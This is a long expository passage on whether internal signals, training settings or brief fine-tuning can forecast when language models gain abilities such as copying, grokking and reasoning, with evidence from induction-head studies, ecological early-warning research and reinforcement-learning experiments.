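Induction heads, the attention heads that continue a repeated sequence, are the best-known case of a component forming inside a language model. Suppose a text begins "Anna Kowalska met Ben" and later mentions "Anna" again. If each word is one token, the model can predict "Kowalska" in two steps:

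1. A **previous-token head** in an earlier layer adds information to each token about the token before it. "Kowalska" now carries the information that it came after "Anna".
2. At the second "Anna", an **induction head** in a later layer looks for a token that came after "Anna". It finds "Kowalska" and raises its probability.

Without the previous-token head, nothing stored at "Kowalska" would connect it to "Anna", so a search for "Anna" would find only the earlier "Anna". The two heads must also be in different layers, because heads in the same layer work at the same time and can't use each other's results.

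*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) analysed 34 transformers during training. Induction heads formed abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. In the same period, the models gained more than 75% of their final in-context learning, measured by how much better they predicted late tokens than early ones. One-layer models never formed induction heads and gained little in-context learning.

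To test whether the heads were responsible, Olsson and colleagues changed the network so that a head could look up a token partly by the token before it. This gave the network the function of a previous-token head from the start. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual.

They also found that removing induction heads from small finished models greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, their evidence was mainly correlational and came from as few as 15 checkpoints per model. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) extended the removal test to somewhat larger models, which had to predict artificial token sequences. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights did no better than chance. A model with 3 billion weights did much worse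 than before but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

These removals were made in finished models. Şahin and colleagues found that some in-context learning develops at the usual time even when training largely suppresses copying.

Tracking the induction heads would have given no warning, because they formed at the same time as the ability. The previous-token head formed earlier. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* reports measurements from five series of public Pythia checkpoints. After about 1 billion tokens, the score for previous-token heads was already around ten times its starting level, while the models' ability to copy was close to zero. By the next checkpoint, at about 2 billion tokens, they copied well. The same order appeared in two generations of OLMo, another family of public models.

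In this case, the measure was chosen in advance. Earlier research had identified the previous-token head in small models, and the study fixed its rules before applying them to OLMo. But researchers knew to look for this head only because they had already seen the ability and figured out how it works.

A previous-token head can also form for other reasons. In ten runs, the study used an artificial language in which knowing the previous token was useful in itself, while preventing the models from learning induction. The head formed in all ten.

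### Abilities that ordinary prompts do not reveal

An evaluator can also miss an ability that has already formed. Park and colleagues' image generator, described earlier, could produce small blue circles before ordinary requests for them worked. The researchers tracked its progress by plotting how often its images had the right colour against how often they had the right size, a kind of plot they call a concept space.

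When asked for a small blue circle early in training, the model produced something closer to one of the shapes it had seen. It tended towards large blue circles if the difference in colour was more obvious than the difference in size, and towards small red ones if the difference in size was more obvious. Later in training, its path through the concept space turned sharply towards small blue circles.

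Around that turn, after about 6,000 training steps, the model could already produce small blue circles reliably in all five runs if the researchers intervened. They either strengthened "blue" in the model's internal activity or exaggerated the colour in the request, changing its red, green and blue values from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7). Both methods began to work at about the same time. Ordinary requests worked only after about 8,000 steps, and in some runs they never did.

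Park and colleagues found a much larger gap in a model trained on photographs of celebrities that included no women wearing hats. Ordinary requests for images of women wearing hats did not work within 2 million training steps, but interventions on the model's internal activity produced them after about 500,000.

An evaluator could have planned the exaggerated request before training began, and it requires only a list of the properties the image should have, not access to the network's internals. However, it gave early warning only of when ordinary requests would work. The underlying ability still appeared suddenly, and neither method produced the right images before it did. Park and colleagues contrast this with grokking, where the internal mechanism builds up gradually. Some other measure might have revealed gradual progress in their model, but the ones they tried did not.

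### Evidence from larger language models

Researchers have since looked for hidden progress in a wider range of tasks and in real language models, but the clearest results still come from artificial tasks. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on ten such tasks. The loss barely improved over large increases in computing power, then dropped abruptly. Before the drop, the models were already learning internal features that the loss did not reflect. Disrupting a single learned feature could severely damage performance, which suggests that the models were using these features.

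Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, tested cause and effect more directly. They trained a one-layer transformer to add neighbouring numbers in a list. To do this, the model has to attend to the right two numbers at each position. Their progress measure is the share of all attention that goes to the right positions:

Σ_right |*A*| / Σ_all |*A*|

Here *A* is the attention the model gives to one position when working out another. The share rose gradually from near 0 to about 0.8, partly while the loss was still flat. The plateau became shorter when Gopalani and Hu artificially strengthened attention to the right positions, and longer when they weakened it. A model that started with the correct attention pattern had no significant plateau, but starting with other finished parts, such as the embeddings, made little difference.

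Computing this measure requires knowing the correct pattern, which is easy to work out for adding neighbours but very hard for writing a computer program. Gopalani and Hu also found two signs that don't require knowing the pattern. During the plateau, the model kept repeating the same output, and its internal states at different positions became nearly identical. Both signs also appeared early in the training of Pythia and OLMo. They indicate that a model is stuck at an early stage, but not which ability it will gain next.

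In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) looked for delayed learning in ordinary language-model training. They trained models with 35 to 130 million weights on web text and tested them on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. They split the pairs by whether the key phrase had appeared word for word in the training text. On five kinds of grammar, the models reached 80% accuracy on pairs with familiar phrases before they did on pairs with unfamiliar ones. The gap was larger than random splits of the same size would usually produce.

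Muckatira and colleagues selected kinds of grammar on which they could measure such a delay and dropped a sixth kind that showed none, so their result is evidence that the delay can happen, but not that it is common. Inside the models, grammatical and ungrammatical sentences became easier to tell apart, and a few attention heads came to link each key word to the word that determines its form. An evaluator with suitable sentence pairs could prepare these measurements before training. But Muckatira and colleagues describe the internal changes as accompanying the improvement, which doesn't show that the changes came first.

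They also criticise an earlier study by Li and others, which looked at grokking in much larger models. That study tested the models only after further fine-tuning, so its results may not reflect pretraining alone. It also defined grokking by the training loss, without a separate set of unseen examples.

A model's internals sometimes keep changing after its score has stopped improving. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compared Pythia checkpoints from between 1 billion and 286 billion tokens of training. Features that responded to particular words gave way to features that responded to whole grammatical categories, even after accuracy on grammar tests had levelled off. Finding out whether the more abstract features make any later ability easier to learn would require an experiment like the ones on enabling changes.

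### Looking for measures that work on any task

Ideally, evaluators would have a measure that works without anyone first solving the task or analysing the network. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) group training examples whose loss changes in similar ways, so they don't need a list of abilities. In both arithmetic and English text, this revealed sudden improvements that the average loss had hidden. People still have to interpret each group. The method detects breakthroughs once they happen, so it would give advance warning of a larger ability only if one of that ability's components had a breakthrough first.

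*Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) offers general measures that work without analyzing the task, and reports that they reveal hidden progress on parities, modular addition and related problems. However, according to the paper, they are harder to interpret than measures built for one task.

General measures can also look better than they are. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* describes a measure, computed without labelled examples, that at first seemed to give 34,200 training steps of warning before networks grokked. In a confirmation test, it raised false alarms on runs where the ability never developed. It was mostly responding to changes the experimenters had made to the training.

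Measures that work on one task can fail on another that seems very similar. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, trained networks to say whether two numbers had the same parity (both even or both odd). In one typical run, the network fitted its training data by epoch 375 but did not reach 95% test accuracy until about epoch 9,600. An adapted version of restricted loss began to fall only about 50 epochs before the test loss did. Weight movement levelled off early in training, and the total size of the weights stayed almost constant for most of the plateau.

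Lin and Wang found that the network did change during the plateau. They took copies of it from many points on the plateau, raised or lowered weight decay for 500 epochs, and then continued training as normal. Early in the plateau, the size of the change in weight decay had no consistent relation to when the network generalised (began getting new examples right). From around epoch 5,000, when test accuracy was still at chance, a larger increase in weight decay made the network generalise sooner, and a larger decrease made it generalise later.

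The same pattern appeared on sparse parities and modular addition. The result for the task with two numbers comes from runs with a long plateau and a sharp rise. Only 105 of the 1,000 runs screened had this shape, so the result may not apply to more typical training.

Researchers could choose this test in advance because it requires no knowledge of how the network solves the task. But it can't give a warning in its present form, because they have to train the copies until they generalise to measure how much the disturbance changed the timing. The single run above required 3,310 copies. Like the replays of frozen bacteria, the test can reveal a difference between two systems that both score at chance, but only after researchers observe how each one develops.

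## Can an internal sign forecast when an ability will arrive?

Yes, in at least one case, the formation of a previous-token head in small language models has forecast when each model would learn to copy repeated sequences. The forecast came after about 85% of the training needed, and it worked because researchers already knew how models copy. Other signs can be used without such knowledge, but researchers have tested them mostly on networks that did gain the ability, so these tests give little evidence of how often the signs would give false alarms.

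### What a forecast needs

To be useful for forecasting, a sign must both correlate strongly with the ability and appear early enough for someone to act. A strong correlation doesn't guarantee that lead time. Suppose that in thirty training runs, the sign always comes earlier in the runs where the ability comes earlier. The correlation would be perfect even if the sign appeared only one step before the ability, or one step after it.

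Evaluators also need two error rates. The miss rate is the share of runs with the ability in which the sign did not appear first. The false-alarm rate is the share of runs without the ability in which the sign appeared, so measuring it requires runs in which the ability never arrives. A forecast should also state its uncertainty, for example as a range of training steps. Ranges described as 90% certain should contain the step at which the ability arrives about nine times in ten. Evaluators should define the sign and the ability before they see the results, since otherwise they can choose whichever definitions fit best.

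Low error rates can still produce many wrong alarms if the ability is rare. Suppose a sign catches 95% of arrivals and gives false alarms in 5% of the other runs, and the ability arrives in 1 run in 20. In 2,000 runs, the results would be:

| | Ability arrives | Ability never arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 95 |
| No alarm | 5 | 1,805 |

If an ability arrives in a share *b* of runs, and the sign has a detection rate *s* and a false-alarm rate *f*, the chance that an alarm is right is *sb*/(*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). For example, if the ability arrives in 5% of runs, and the sign has a 95% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, half the alarms are wrong. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would raise the chance that an alarm is right from 50% to 83%. With the original sign, this chance would be 95% if the ability arrived in half of all runs. The absence of an alarm is more informative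 in the example, because the ability arrives in only 0.3% of the runs without one. But for an ability that no model has yet shown, nobody knows *b*, so nobody can say how much an alarm should worry them.

### Warnings of collapse in ecology

Ecologists ran into these problems when they looked for signs that a fishery, lake or grassland was about to collapse. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) explains why such signs might exist. As a system approaches a tipping point, where a small change can shift it into a very different state, it recovers more slowly from disturbances. Its state at one moment therefore depends more on its state the moment before (rising autocorrelation). The effects of successive disturbances also accumulate, so the system fluctuates more.

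In a simple model, the system's distance *y* from its resting state follows *y*ₙ₊₁ = *ay*ₙ + *σε*ₙ, where *a* is the share of a disturbance that remains after one period and *σε*ₙ is a new random disturbance of typical size *σ*. The variance of *y* is *σ*²/(1 − *a*²), which is 1.3*σ*² when *a* is 0.5, 5.3*σ*² when *a* is 0.9 and 50*σ*² when *a* is 0.99.

Scheffer and colleagues cited an analysis that found rising autocorrelation before each of eight abrupt climate changes. They also warned that such signs could give false alarms and miss some transitions, and that the timing of a transition would remain hard to predict.

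Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, estimated the error rates of early warning signals. For each of three data sets, they fitted one model of a stable system and one of a system approaching a tipping point. They generated 500 artificial series from each model and checked how well rising variance distinguished the two groups. They compared this with a more specific test based on which of the two models fits a series better.

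| Data set | Collapses caught at 5% false alarms (variance / model test) | False alarms when catching 90% of collapses (variance / model test) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 25% / 61% | 49% / 55% |
| Water fleas in a laboratory | 5% / 34% | 81% / 35% |
| Antarctic ice core | 5.4% / 100% | 93% / 0% |

For the water fleas, an alarm based on variance was as likely in a stable system as in one heading for collapse, so it could not help tell the two apart. The conditions also favoured the warning signs, because the artificial data followed the theory behind them.

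In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012), the same two researchers identified a reason why tests on historical collapses can make warning signs look too reliable. They simulated populations under constant conditions, so that none was approaching a tipping point, and selected 266 that had died out by chance. Variance and autocorrelation tended to rise before these collapses too, because a population that dies out by chance must move quickly away from its usual size. Someone who studied only the collapsed populations might conclude that the signs had detected a worsening environment. The model test did not make this mistake in any of the 266 cases. Boettiger and Hastings note that experiments with many copies of a system avoid the problem, because researchers also see the copies that survive.

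Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always show the warning signs but never have such a transition. Error rates also depend on the threshold for issuing a warning. In *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse*, a loose threshold gave warnings up to 16 days ahead, but with a false-positive rate above 50%. A stricter threshold lowered that rate to about 10% but detected at most 65% of the collapses.

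The theory behind these signs describes a system resting near an equilibrium. A network in training is still changing, so there is little reason to expect the signs to apply to it. The statistical mistakes, however, can occur in any field.

### Signs that do not depend on the task

Several proposed signs for neural networks are general in the same way as rising variance. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, measures whether the order of training examples matters. Starting from the same weights, one copy of the network trains on batch A and then batch B, and another trains on B and then A. The measure is the distance between the two copies' weights, scaled by the size of the updates:

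‖*θ*_AB − *θ*_BA‖ / (‖*ηg*_A‖ × ‖*ηg*_B‖)

Here *θ* stands for the weights and *ηg* for the update from one batch. The result is zero if the order makes no difference, and it grows as the loss landscape (the loss as a function of the weights) becomes more curved.

Xu tested this on two tasks that networks grok: turning commands such as "jump twice" into actions, and tracking how deeply brackets are nested. The alarm went off when the measure passed both ten times its starting level and a fixed minimum. This happened before grokking in 11 of the 12 runs that grokked the commands, and in at least 14 of the 15 that grokked the brackets. Suppressing the related weight changes delayed or prevented grokking, so the measure may reflect part of the process that causes it.

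The alarm was a poor guide to timing, however. In three bracket runs that differed only in their random seed, the order was exactly reversed:

| Alarm (step) | Grokking (step) |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 44,000 |
| 9,000 | 32,000 |
| 13,500 | 29,000 |

Xu reports that lead time grows predictably with the time a network takes to grok. This relationship can't be used to forecast, because it requires knowing when the network will grok. It is also partly automatic, since an alarm that always comes early has a lead time almost equal to the time to grokking. False alarms are also a concern, because in Xu's earlier work on modular arithmetic, networks that never grokked still showed 30- to 50-fold growth in curvature, well above the tenfold growth that is one condition of the alarm rule.

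Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, compared five general measures and found only one, RankMe, reliable. RankMe estimates how many dimensions a network uses to represent a set of examples. It equals exp(−Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*), where *pᵢ* is the share of the total strength in direction *i*. Its value is 4 when four directions are equally strong and close to 1 when one direction dominates.

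In six small transformers learning eight kinds of task, such as sorting and multiplication, RankMe fell sharply in the first 200 to 1,000 steps and then recovered. In every hard case, the fall came before the network learned the task. But the fall always happens so early that it would precede almost anything a network learns later. In the Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights, RankMe for a logical deduction task reached its lowest point at step 32, while accuracy was 24% at step 50,000 and 50% at step 143,000.

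Billa concludes that RankMe can be used to predict whether an ability will arrive, but not when. One of Billa's results weakens even the first claim. RankMe fell and recovered in the same way in the Pythia model with 410 million weights, but that model's accuracy on the deduction task peaked at 28% and then dropped to 4%. This was a false positive by the 50% standard that Billa used for the small transformers.

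Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, used a measure called the local learning coefficient to divide training into stages. The coefficient is lower when there are more ways to change the weights slightly without changing the loss. In a language model with 3 million weights, they placed a boundary wherever the coefficient briefly levelled off:

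| Training steps | Main change in the model |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | Learns which tokens tend to follow each other |
| 900 to 6,500 | Learns common short phrases |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Forms previous-token heads |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Forms induction heads and begins learning from context |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

The stages coincided with these changes, and Hoogland and colleagues did not try to forecast anything. The heads that later did the copying began working together in the second stage, before the model's output or attention measurably changed. The researchers saw this because they knew which heads to examine. The coefficient can reveal a change even when nobody knew to look for it, but someone then has to work out what changed. When Billa tested it as a warning sign, it peaked at around step 400 and then declined, with no distinct change before an ability arrived.

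Spectral measures, which track the relative strength of the main directions in a network's weights or activity, have similar problems. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (2026) reports that one such measure shifted at the same time as the loss plateaued. Xu found that a spectral measure changed before grokking on brackets and modular arithmetic, but after it on commands. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026), the spectra of attention heads' weights correlated at most weakly (no more than 0.29) with how strongly the heads specialised in copying. Max Hennick and Guillaume Corlouer (2026) derived spectral warnings for four kinds of sudden change in networks but, according to *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, gave no lead times, false-alarm rates or calibrated uncertainty.

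### A forecast of when models learn to copy

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, by Gunner Levi Howe, examines this question for one ability, copying a repeated sequence. The internal sign is the previous-token head, which the induction heads that do the copying rely on. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, varying only the random seed. A model counted as able to copy when repetition lowered its loss by 2 units in two tests in a row, which is roughly a sevenfold increase in the probability of the right token.

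Howe compared the previous-token head with an alarm based on training loss, set at the threshold that worked best in hindsight, and with the slight, gradual improvement in copying that came before the jump.

| Sign | Rank correlation with the arrival of copying | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | 0.977 | 975 steps |
| Training loss | 0.977 | 50 steps |
| Gradual improvement in copying | −0.03 | – |

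A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the 30 runs showed the sign in exactly the same order as they gained the ability. The loss rule ranked the runs as well as the previous-token head did, but it mostly detected the jump as it happened, and in at least one run it came 25 steps late. Howe had planned to judge the signs by correlation alone, and reports that this was a mistake.

In the 30 runs, the models learned to copy somewhere between steps 5,650 and 7,400. From that range alone, someone could have predicted the step for another run to within about 900 steps. Using the previous-token head as a sign narrowed the margin to 150 steps either way. Howe set this margin using 15 of the runs, and the predictions for the other 15 were all within it.

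### Runs in which the ability cannot arrive

To measure false alarms, Howe trained 15 more models that could not learn to copy. Ten were trained on text without repetition, and five had only one layer. None of them triggered the alarm. Howe had expected the ten models trained without repetition to form a previous-token head anyway, but such a head was no use to them because each token in this language could be predicted from the one before it.

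The simple sign failed in the artificial language described in the previous section, where the head is useful for other reasons. It gave a false alarm in all ten runs in which the models could not learn to copy.

A combined sign worked better. It required the head and a slight improvement in copying to appear in the same test, a rule Howe had fixed before running the models. It gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs. In ten other models that did learn to copy, it correctly predicted the order in which they learned, and it appeared a median of 1,900 steps before the ability did. But the slight improvement in copying is an early trace of the ability, so this method can't forecast an ability that leaves no trace in a graded score until it arrives.

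Across all the copying experiments, Howe counts no false alarms in 33 blocked runs that used the right sign. By the 3/*n* rule, this is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as about 9%. If an ability arrived in 1 run in 20, a 9% rate would make nearly two-thirds of alarms wrong, even if the sign caught every arrival. Only ten of the 33 runs used the language on which the simple sign had failed, and ten runs without a false alarm are compatible with a rate as high as 26%.

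### Blind tests

A rule may fit only the runs used to develop it, so Howe recorded the simple rule publicly and then tested it, unchanged, on new models. With a wider network and less repetition in the text, the forecast range contained the true date in all ten runs. With a different artificial language, it did so in nine of ten, as expected for a 90% range. The rule gave no false alarms in six new blocked runs.

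Howe next looked for changes that would break the rule. Halving the learning rate, which sets the size of each training update, made the gap between alarm and ability about 2.3 times longer. Halving the batch size (the number of text sequences in each update) lengthened it by about the same factor. A forecast that assumed a fixed lead of 975 steps would have been badly wrong in both cases.

The alarm came at a more stable fraction of the training needed for copying, with a median of 84% and a range of 74% to 90% across 80 runs. Howe replaced the fixed lead with a forecast that copying would begin at 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm's step. The forecast was correct in all five runs of a third blind test, which used a new learning rate. But it is less precise than the old rule. After an alarm at step 5,000, it gives a range of 1,250 steps instead of 300.

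Forecasts of grokking were less successful. Howe analysed 466 runs on modular arithmetic and on recognising handwritten digits. In one set of arithmetic runs, no rule could keep false alarms to 5%, because networks that were unable to generalise showed more apparent progress than successful networks did before grokking. For digits, a forecast that combined several measures gave a median lead of 10,400 steps, or 60% of the delay before grokking. This forecast failed when Howe changed the training method to control the total size of the weights, which disrupted the measures that had kept false alarms low.

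### Forecasting from the training settings

For induction heads, researchers can make a forecast before training even begins. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the number of updates *U* before the heads form depends on the batch size *B* and the context size *C*, the number of tokens in each sequence:

*U* = *e*^13.26 / (*B*^0.37 × *C*^0.62)

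With a context of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 2,800 updates for a batch size of 16 and 780 for a batch size of 512. Larger batches need fewer updates but more text, about 410 million tokens in this example instead of 46 million.

The correlation between predicted and observed token counts was 0.986 for models with 50 million to 7 billion weights. Model size made no significant difference. When Aoyama and colleagues repeated six of the settings with two more seeds each, the timing changed little. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* reports that five series of Pythia checkpoints, all with the same batch and context sizes, began copying at the same point, which also fits the equation.

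Howe's internal sign can be used to distinguish between runs with the same settings, for which the equation gives a single date. But the slowest of Howe's 30 runs took only 1.31 times as long as the fastest, a small difference compared with the effect of changing the settings. The equation would therefore be more useful for estimating the date when planning a training run, and the internal sign could refine that estimate later.

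The equation predicts when induction heads will form but can't predict whether they will. They never formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer. Aoyama and colleagues found that whether induction heads form depends on how often pairs of tokens recur in the text and how reliably the second token follows the first.

### Obstacles in larger models

Howe alone designed, ran and scored the tests, and recorded the predictions in the project's own repository. The results cover one ability, and the forecasts were for two-layer models trained on artificial languages. The equation from Aoyama and colleagues covers much larger models but the same ability, and they could fit it only because they had watched induction heads form many times.

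Howe acknowledges that the method is not ready for the largest models. Researchers don't know the precursors of most of the abilities that worry them. A developer usually trains a very large model only once, so it has no other runs from which to estimate a lead time. Developers also change their training methods between models, so a rule that worked on one model could fail on the next.

The lack of blocked runs is the easiest of these problems to work on. Howe suggests creating them by removing whatever teaches the ability from the training data, or by using a network design that can't support it. Developers could do this with small models, but they would first need to know what teaches the ability, and the false-alarm rate they measured might not hold for larger models.

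## Can brief training reveal what a model is close to learning?

Two models can score at chance on the same task even though one would learn it from a few hundred examples and the other would need many thousands. An evaluator can tell them apart by giving both the same small amount of training and measuring how much their scores rise. Like the replays of frozen bacteria, this test can detect enabling changes, and it doesn't require knowing how the model works inside.

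Researchers have used the gains from brief training to forecast when larger models would rise above chance on four benchmarks. They made these forecasts from models trained with roughly a quarter to a half as much computing power. The gains are hard to interpret, because training can create an ability as well as reveal one, and a model that gains nothing may still be close to learning the ability.

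### Forecasting emergence by fine-tuning

*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenLLaMA, a family of public language models with 3, 7 and 13 billion weights, on four benchmarks. With only a few examples in the prompt, the smallest model stayed near chance on all four, while the larger two had begun to improve by the end of their training. Fine-tuning on a benchmark's own training examples let weaker checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) improve too. The more examples the researchers used, the weaker a checkpoint could be and still rise above chance.

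Like Du and colleagues, they measured a model's strength by its pretraining loss instead of its size. They described the benchmark score as

score = *A* × max(*E* − *L*, 0) + *B*

where *L* is the loss, *B* is the score at chance and *A* is how steeply the score rises. *E* is the loss at which it starts to rise, called the point of emergence. Loss falls as models get stronger, so a higher *E* means that weaker models can do the task. With *D* fine-tuning examples, the point of emergence closely followed

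*E*(*D*) = *k*(log *D*)^*α* + *C*

where *k*, *α* and *C* are constants fitted to the results. A forecast takes four steps:

1. Choose six to nine checkpoints of the small model.
2. Fine-tune copies of each one on different amounts of data, from the full training set down to a small fraction of it.
3. Fit both formulas together to all the scores.
4. Extend the curve down to the handful of examples that would go in a prompt. This gives the loss at which a model should manage the task without fine-tuning.

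The 7- and 13-billion-weight models then showed where emergence really happened:

| Benchmark | Predicted loss | Actual loss | 90% range | Lead in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 1.855 | 1.814 | 1.825 to 1.869 | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 2.006 | 1.984 | 1.813 to 2.003 | 3.9 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 1.830 | 1.827 | 1.781 to 1.843 | 1.9 times |
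| CoLA (judging grammar) | 1.769 | 1.833 | 1.712 to 1.804 | 2.3 times |

Snell and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if it came within 0.1 of the actual loss, and all four did. This standard is fairly loose, since a difference of 0.1 separates the 13-billion-weight and 34-billion-weight models in Meta's Llama 2 series. The uncertainty ranges were also too narrow for two of the four benchmarks. The ability appeared later than the predicted range on MMLU and earlier on CoLA, which would be the worse mistake with a dangerous ability.

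The last column shows how far ahead the method worked, measured in training compute. The researchers left out the latest checkpoints, then compared the compute used to train the strongest remaining one with the compute used to train the first model to show the ability. On CommonsenseQA, leaving out one checkpoint raised the error from 0.003 to 0.985. For comparison, OpenAI has predicted some scores from models trained with a thousandth of the compute, but only for abilities that smaller models had already begun to show.

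The experiment can't provide a false-alarm rate, because Snell and colleagues chose benchmarks on which larger models were known to improve. To measure that rate, they would need tasks that a small model improves at with fine-tuning but that its larger successors still fail without fine-tuning.

They also forecast the point of emergence on APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. The Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights solved between 0.04% and 0.16% of these problems. Fine-tuning shifted the point of emergence here too, and the fitted curve put it at about 325 billion weights, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody has been able to check this forecast, because doing so would require a larger Llama 2 model trained on the same data.

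### Two models with the same score and different prospects

Reinforcement learning can also reveal differences between models that look alike. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi and colleagues trained two models with about 3 billion weights each, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one answer is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

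Both models began with similarly low scores and went through the same 250 steps of training. Around step 30, Qwen began to write much longer answers and get more of them right. It finished at about 60%, and Llama at about 30%.

Gandhi and colleagues looked for the cause in four habits: checking results, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Before training, Qwen showed all four much more often than Llama did. To test whether the habits mattered, the researchers fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 worked games that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display them. After the same reinforcement learning, this version of Llama matched or beat Qwen.

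Three further experiments helped to identify what the examples had taught:

- **Wrong answers.** The researchers used only examples that displayed the habits but reached the wrong answer. Llama improved just as much as with correct examples.
- **Empty reasoning.** They replaced the reasoning with nothing, or with filler of the same length. Llama then finished at about 30 to 35%, as it had without any preparation.
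- **Different material.** They trained Llama further on 8.3 million tokens of general mathematical text rewritten to display the habits. It again matched Qwen, while the same amount of text with few signs of the habits helped little.

The wrong-answer result is the most informative, because it makes it unlikely that Llama just learned solutions from Claude. The filler result rules out answer length as the explanation. Together, these results are good evidence that the habits caused the larger gains, at least for this game and these small models. They don't show that a model could never improve without the habits.

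The habits are part of skilled play, since the trained models used them, but they barely affected the starting scores. An evaluator could have counted them before any reinforcement learning, and counting takes much less compute than training. But which habits matter may depend on the task. In the version of Llama taught all four, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking and weakened the other two.

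### Chain-of-thought prompting

Sometimes a better prompt is enough to reveal an ability. In 2022, researchers at Google popularised chain-of-thought prompting, in which the examples in the prompt include the working as well as the answer. The model then writes out its own steps before answering. Large models solved many more mathematics problems this way, with no change to their weights. This is a clear case of an unexpressed ability, because anyone testing the same models with ordinary prompts would have underestimated them.

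The ability still depended on the written steps. Writing them out lets a model use earlier results in later steps and do more computation before it answers. So chain-of-thought prompting revealed what a model could do with written steps, and the model could still be unable to solve the same problem without them.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested an even smaller change. It compared a base model of 4 billion weights with a version trained by reinforcement learning, using 120 problems from the American competition AIME. The trained version always began its answers with the word "Alright". When the researchers made the base model begin with that word and write the rest itself, its score rose from 10.0% to 13.2%. The trained version scored 19.3%, so one word recovered about a third of the gain.

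On MMLU, Snell and colleagues found that increasing the number of examples in the prompt from zero to five had no meaningful effect on the point of emergence. Prefix tuning, which trains a short string of artificial inputs to place before the question and leaves the weights unchanged, had no meaningful effect either. But a rank-1 update, which is a very restricted change to the weights, shifted the point of emergence about as much as full fine-tuning. An evaluator who tried only prompts would have missed what a small amount of training could bring out.

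### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Since 2025, researchers have argued over whether reinforcement learning gives models new reasoning abilities or makes them use existing ones more reliably. The dispute mainly concerns training in which a program checks each answer and rewards correct ones. It affects how to interpret a gain from brief training. If the base model could already solve a problem occasionally, the training mostly revealed an existing ability.

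Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used repeated sampling to test this. They measured pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. These are the results for a model of 7 billion weights on difficult mathematics problems:

| Reinforcement learning | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
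|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the model's score when it had one attempt at each problem, but with many attempts, it solved fewer problems than it had before training. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming problems and problems that include images. On the 30 AIME problems from 2024, the base model solved 23 at least once, and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had not solved.

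With hundreds of attempts, a model might reach some answers by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the working for the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one solution with valid working for 24 of 25 such problems. Lucky guesses are also very unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a set of tests.

Researchers concluded that current reinforcement learning keeps a model within the limits of its base model. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's worked solutions did better no matter how many attempts it was allowed.

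#### Gains hidden by losses

A model can learn to solve new problems even when the total number it can solve falls. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, followed the problems that a base model had failed 256 times in a row. Some became solvable during training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems.

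They attribute the losses to training on problems the model can already solve some of the time. The model typically makes eight attempts at each problem. If one succeeds, its success rate is probably around one in eight, so it would almost certainly solve the problem within 256 attempts without more training. Training further on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it makes the model's answers less varied, which can stop it from solving other problems. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks.

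A model can fail a problem 256 times even if it was already able to solve it. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average, it has a 77% chance of failing all 256, and it could then pass a second round without having learned anything. The restricted training is stronger evidence because it compares results on whole benchmarks, not only on problems the model had failed. The gain can still be only a few problems. With the method that Chen and colleagues developed from this finding, pass@256 on AIME 2025 rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, which is three more problems out of 30.

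#### New combinations of old skills

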